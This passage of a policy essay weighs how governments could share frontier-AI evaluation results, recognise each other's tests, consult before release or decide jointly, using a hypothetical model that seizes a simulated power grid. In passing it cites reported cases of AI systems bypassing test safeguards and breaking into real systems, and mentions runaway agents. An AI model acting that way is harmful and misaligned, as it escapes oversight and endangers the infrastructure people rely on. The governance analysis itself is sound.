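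Suppose a developer in Country B lets the public institute in Country A test a model three weeks before its release. The model takes control of a simulated power grid without human help in six attempts out of ten. B's institute used less computing power and saw the model succeed once in ten attempts. An electricity company in Country C, which has no institute, wants to buy access on the day of release to look for flaws in its own network.

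### Exchanging findings

Under an exchange of findings, A sends the other two governments the score, the test conditions and the type of control equipment that the model attacked, but keeps the tasks and prompts secret. B's officials can see that the computing budget probably explains why their institute got a lower score. C can ask its electricity company to wait, or let it go ahead under supervision, and A can warn its grid operators. Each government decides for itself, and the developer may still release the model on schedule.

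This fails if the developer let A test the model only on condition that the results stayed secret, because A then cannot warn C. A warning could also help someone in C attack a neighbour's grid by revealing which model to buy.

Governments have gone further with this design than with the others, though their promises are loose. Britain and Canada plan regular exchanges on model capabilities. In November 2026 British and Norwegian ministers committed to explore similar exchanges between their testing bodies. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records this commitment but creates no legal obligations.

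A larger group met in Paris three days earlier. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), the signatories agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. A's result about the power grid is sensitive, so it would fall under the part on rapid alerts and incident reporting, where the signatories agreed mainly to strengthen existing arrangements and to explore whether a new mechanism would help.

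The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), included six governments. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone were on the Dutch list a day later. The United States was on neither list, although Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed. The developers promised to support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which seems to let them continue what they already do. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration lacks effective means of enforcement.

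Companies also exchange findings without governments. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that runs an information-sharing programme. Its members agreed in 2025 to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Developers can act on such warnings the same day by changing their own safeguards. In the power grid case, B's developer could warn its competitors that models of this strength can attack control equipment. But the grid operators in A and C would learn of it only if somebody in the programme chose to tell them.

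### Recognizing another country's tests

Suppose C bars its power companies from using a frontier model unless a recognized institute has cleared it. Mutual recognition helps C a good deal because C has no testers of its own. But if C accepts a certificate from any member, the developer will present B's certificate and the sale will go ahead. C can still decide how to act on a test result, but it no longer judges whether the test was adequate.

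Letting developers choose among certificates makes wrong passes much more likely. If each of three institutes has a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous ability, and their mistakes are independent, a developer that can go to all three and use the best result has a 49 per cent chance of getting at least one wrong pass. If a single failed test suspends every certificate, the model keeps its certificates only when all three institutes miss the ability, which happens less than 1 per cent of the time. The stricter rule also fails more safe models. If each institute wrongly fails 5 per cent of safe models, about 14 per cent will fail at least one test.

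Rasser wants the United States to create an AI security review agency by law, with its own emergency powers and "a path toward allied mutual recognition". His main reason is domestic, since he argues that without a standard process the government has to choose between doing nothing and using blunt tools such as the June order on Anthropic's models. To the objection that industry or politicians would capture the agency, he replies that the existing system is worse, because one company's untested claims about another's product can already lead to a shutdown. He would put every frontier developer through the same process.

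That is a good argument for an agency, but it leaves more open about how allies should recognize each other's evaluations. If allies accepted American verdicts and the United States did not accept theirs, the arrangement would formalize the dependence that worried them in June. For recognition to be mutual, an American agency would have to re-examine a model it had already cleared if that model failed a British test.

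*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed certifying countries instead of models. A new international organization would check whether a country's regulation of AI met agreed standards, much as the UN's aviation body audits how governments oversee their airlines. Each country would still regulate its own developers, so international inspectors would not have to enter every company. To enforce the standards, other members would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to send those countries advanced chips.

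In the power grid case, C would check that B held a certificate and leave approval of the model to B's regulator. B would risk losing its certificate if its regulator kept clearing models like this one, but the loss would come too late to affect this sale. The threat of an import ban is also hard to believe when B is the United States, because few governments could cut their economies off from American AI, and the US government would know that.

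### Consulting before release

The no-undercut rule applies once a member has refused a sale. Most governments have no power to refuse the release of an AI model, so a similar rule for deployment would have to start from an evaluation result. If country A's result crossed an agreed score, country B would have to ask its developer to wait, perhaps for 14 days, while officials from both countries examined the evidence. B would make its own decision and give A a written answer.

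A and B learn more than they would by exchanging findings, because they have a reason to compare logs. B might repeat the test with A's computing budget and find the same ability. B could then let the developer release the model with a filter against attacks on control equipment, and let C's electricity company use an unfiltered version under supervision. C has no right to this information unless it is a member or the rule covers prospective buyers.

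The rule would give developers a reason to avoid strict testers, since a 14-day wait would shorten their lead. As long as testing is voluntary, B's developer could avoid the wait next time by not giving A the model. B also needs the legal power to delay a release, because otherwise it cannot stop the release it is consulting about.

The *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, launched at the United Nations on 21 September 2026, includes a proposal close to this design. Its signatories want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". They also call for mandatory testing before deployment, with enough access for qualified evaluators, and for governments to share reports of serious incidents. They cite recent cases of AI systems bypassing test safeguards and breaking into real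 systems as a reason to act now.

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) had 22 signatories at its launch. They were leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya and Singapore, and from the European Commission. No American or Chinese leader signed at the launch, nor did the leaders of Britain, France or Japan, who signed in Paris seven weeks later. Most of the signatories therefore resemble A or C, while the two governments that host most of the leading developers are missing. A meeting about a crossed threshold would achieve little if B did not attend. The signatories also have no common thresholds yet.

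### Deciding together

Under a joint decision, B's developer could release the model or sell access to C's electricity company only if the members allowed it. Every member would need to see enough evidence to vote, so this design spreads sensitive information furthest. It also gives A, which bears some of the risk of an attack, a vote on those decisions.

The result depends heavily on what happens when members disagree. In CoCom, one objection was enough to stop a sale because the default was a ban. AI developers, by contrast, may normally release their models. If the members had to agree unanimously before restricting a model, B alone could block restrictions on its developer's model.

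Suppose a coalition has ten members, as the Network does, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of misjudging a model. If one objection blocks a release, the group will block a harmless model 65 per cent of the time. If restrictions need unanimity, it will fail to restrict a dangerous model equally often. Majority voting would produce far fewer mistakes, but B might then have to stop its own company after losing a vote, an obligation CoCom's members never accepted.

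A joint decision can also fail for commercial reasons. If A has a developer of its own, B will suspect that A's objection is meant to help that developer catch up. French officials had the same suspicion about their CoCom partners. C's electricity company could also wait for an open-weight model with the same ability. None of the proposals above would give a group of governments a vote on particular models.

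### The case for national decisions

The best argument for leaving these decisions to each government is that the right answer can differ from country to country. If A's grid runs on old equipment that will take two years to replace, A has good reason to want the model withheld. C's company may be able to repair its network in a month and would be safer with the model. A single decision would not suit all three countries.

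A government also answers to its own voters for a blackout, or for the jobs lost when a company cannot sell its product, whereas officials from nine other countries do not. National decisions are faster and let B repair its own systems first. They also preserve some independence of judgement, because if ten governments act on one joint assessment and the testers missed something, all ten make the same mistake.

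These arguments are strongest for decisions about use within a country, such as whether C's electricity company may buy access. They are weaker for decisions about release, because an attacker who uses B's model can black out a city in A. They are weakest when a developer wants to publish a model's weights, because nobody can recall published weights. A government could reasonably keep control over hosted access while promising to consult its partners before its developers publish the weights of models above a certain level of ability.

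### What members need at home

As with CoCom's controls on know-how, members can promise only what their own laws allow. A government needs access to models and permission to pass results on before it can exchange findings. Recognizing each other's evaluations requires competent testers and criteria that other countries can inspect. Consultation is useful only if a government can delay a release, and a joint decision has no effect unless the government can forbid one. Britain, whose institute depends on developers granting access voluntarily, could contribute a great deal to an exchange but much less to a joint restriction.

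The United States matters most, and its arrangements are new. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. The order directed national security agencies to develop classified tests of cyber ability. A model that scores above a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access before they release the model to selected "trusted partners". The government finished the voluntary testing framework by its August deadline, and Stanciuc reported that talks on the next steps had begun.

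The 30 days would be a natural time to consult allies, whose testers could work alongside the Americans. But an ally cannot easily accept a test's result when the tasks and the threshold are secret. It would have to take the result on trust or receive the details through intelligence channels.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes two main criticisms of the order. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standards and decides which models meet them, so no outsider can catch a mistake. The government has also published no criteria for trusted partners, so nobody can judge whether a company qualifies.

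The Federation, a policy research group, suggests that federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory should act as third-party assessors, while cleared officials keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does. Both changes would help allies, but published criteria would probably help more, since a foreign hospital or power company could then see whether it had any chance of access. The research centres would reassure allies less because they work under contract for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

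Members of Congress want to go further. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups told Senate leaders in September that voluntary transparency would "continue to fall short" without binding federal standards, and asked for mandatory independent audits. By 4 December there were three major proposals, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

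| Proposal | Main feature | What it could add to a coalition |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Schiff) | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | A fixed point at which allies could be heard |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators work inside AI companies | Evidence that the government gathers itself and could share |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Trahan's revision) | The least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards | A regulator for allies to deal with, and a power to block releases |

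Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July. It would have required independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It was also meant to prevent a patchwork of state laws, whereas none of the three December proposals would override stronger state rules.

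The administration is moving towards outside checks without waiting for Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Allies could ask for the audit results, but they would still need the developer's or Washington's consent to see them.

The power to block a model would make consultation with the United States worthwhile, because American officials could act on what an ally told them. It would also make it easier for those officials to restrict a model without consulting anyone. It matters to allies whether these bills require the regulator to give reasons and allow it to share its evidence abroad.

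### A small group or one that includes China

A small group of close allies could share the most. Its members could exchange test tasks and raw logs without risking the kind of veto Russia has used in Wassenaar. But the group would have little influence over Chinese developers, whose open-weight models trail the American frontier by months. Suppose Country B is China and the developer has already published the model. Country A can test it without permission, and Country C can download it without buying anything. Country A can still warn other grid operators, but it is too late to consult or decide jointly.

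*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines whether cooperation in each area might advance dangerous capabilities in general, help the rival catch up, expose other secrets, or create opportunities for sabotage. It concludes that verification methods and shared protocols are easier to cooperate on than evaluations and computing infrastructure.

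Evaluations are awkward to share because good testers learn how to get more out of a model. Telling a model to "think step by step" improved its scores on many tests, and developers later built the same instruction into some products. A shared test of hacking ability would also let a rival measure its progress towards a better hacking model. In joint exercises, partners may need access to each other's models and test systems, which a hostile partner could tamper with.

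Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. Rivals could agree on what counts as an AI incident, for example, without revealing how any model works. Verification means checking a specific claim, such as how much computing power a developer used, and can be designed to limit what inspectors see. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. Even so, inspectors might learn about a data centre's security, or one side might build a hidden flaw into a jointly designed device. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying people to find flaws.

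The ranking rests on reasoning about each area, not on a record of what past cooperation leaked, so it is more a guide than a finding. There is at least one encouraging precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The designs could be explained without giving away weapons secrets, and each country was safer if the other's weapons could not go off by accident. A method for shutting down a runaway AI agent might be shared on the same grounds, provided it did not also help to build better agents.

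The United States and China have begun to talk directly about AI. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that after a summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control".

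An incident channel is a narrow exchange of findings, which fits Bucknall and colleagues' advice fairly well. Its value depends on what each side thinks it must report. If B is China and one of its agents attacks a foreign power grid, a call to Washington could help American operators within hours. The call would not help operators in A or C unless Washington passed the warning on.

The choice of members also affects countries that buy frontier models. The signatories of the September call wanted countries in every region to have access to "trusted evaluation", and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* notes that France brought Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea into this year's G7 discussions. Such countries will buy frontier models whether or not they belong to a coalition. A small group could keep its test tasks and methods to itself and still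 send them warnings, as A did for C. Without those warnings, C's electricity company would have to rely on what the developer told it.
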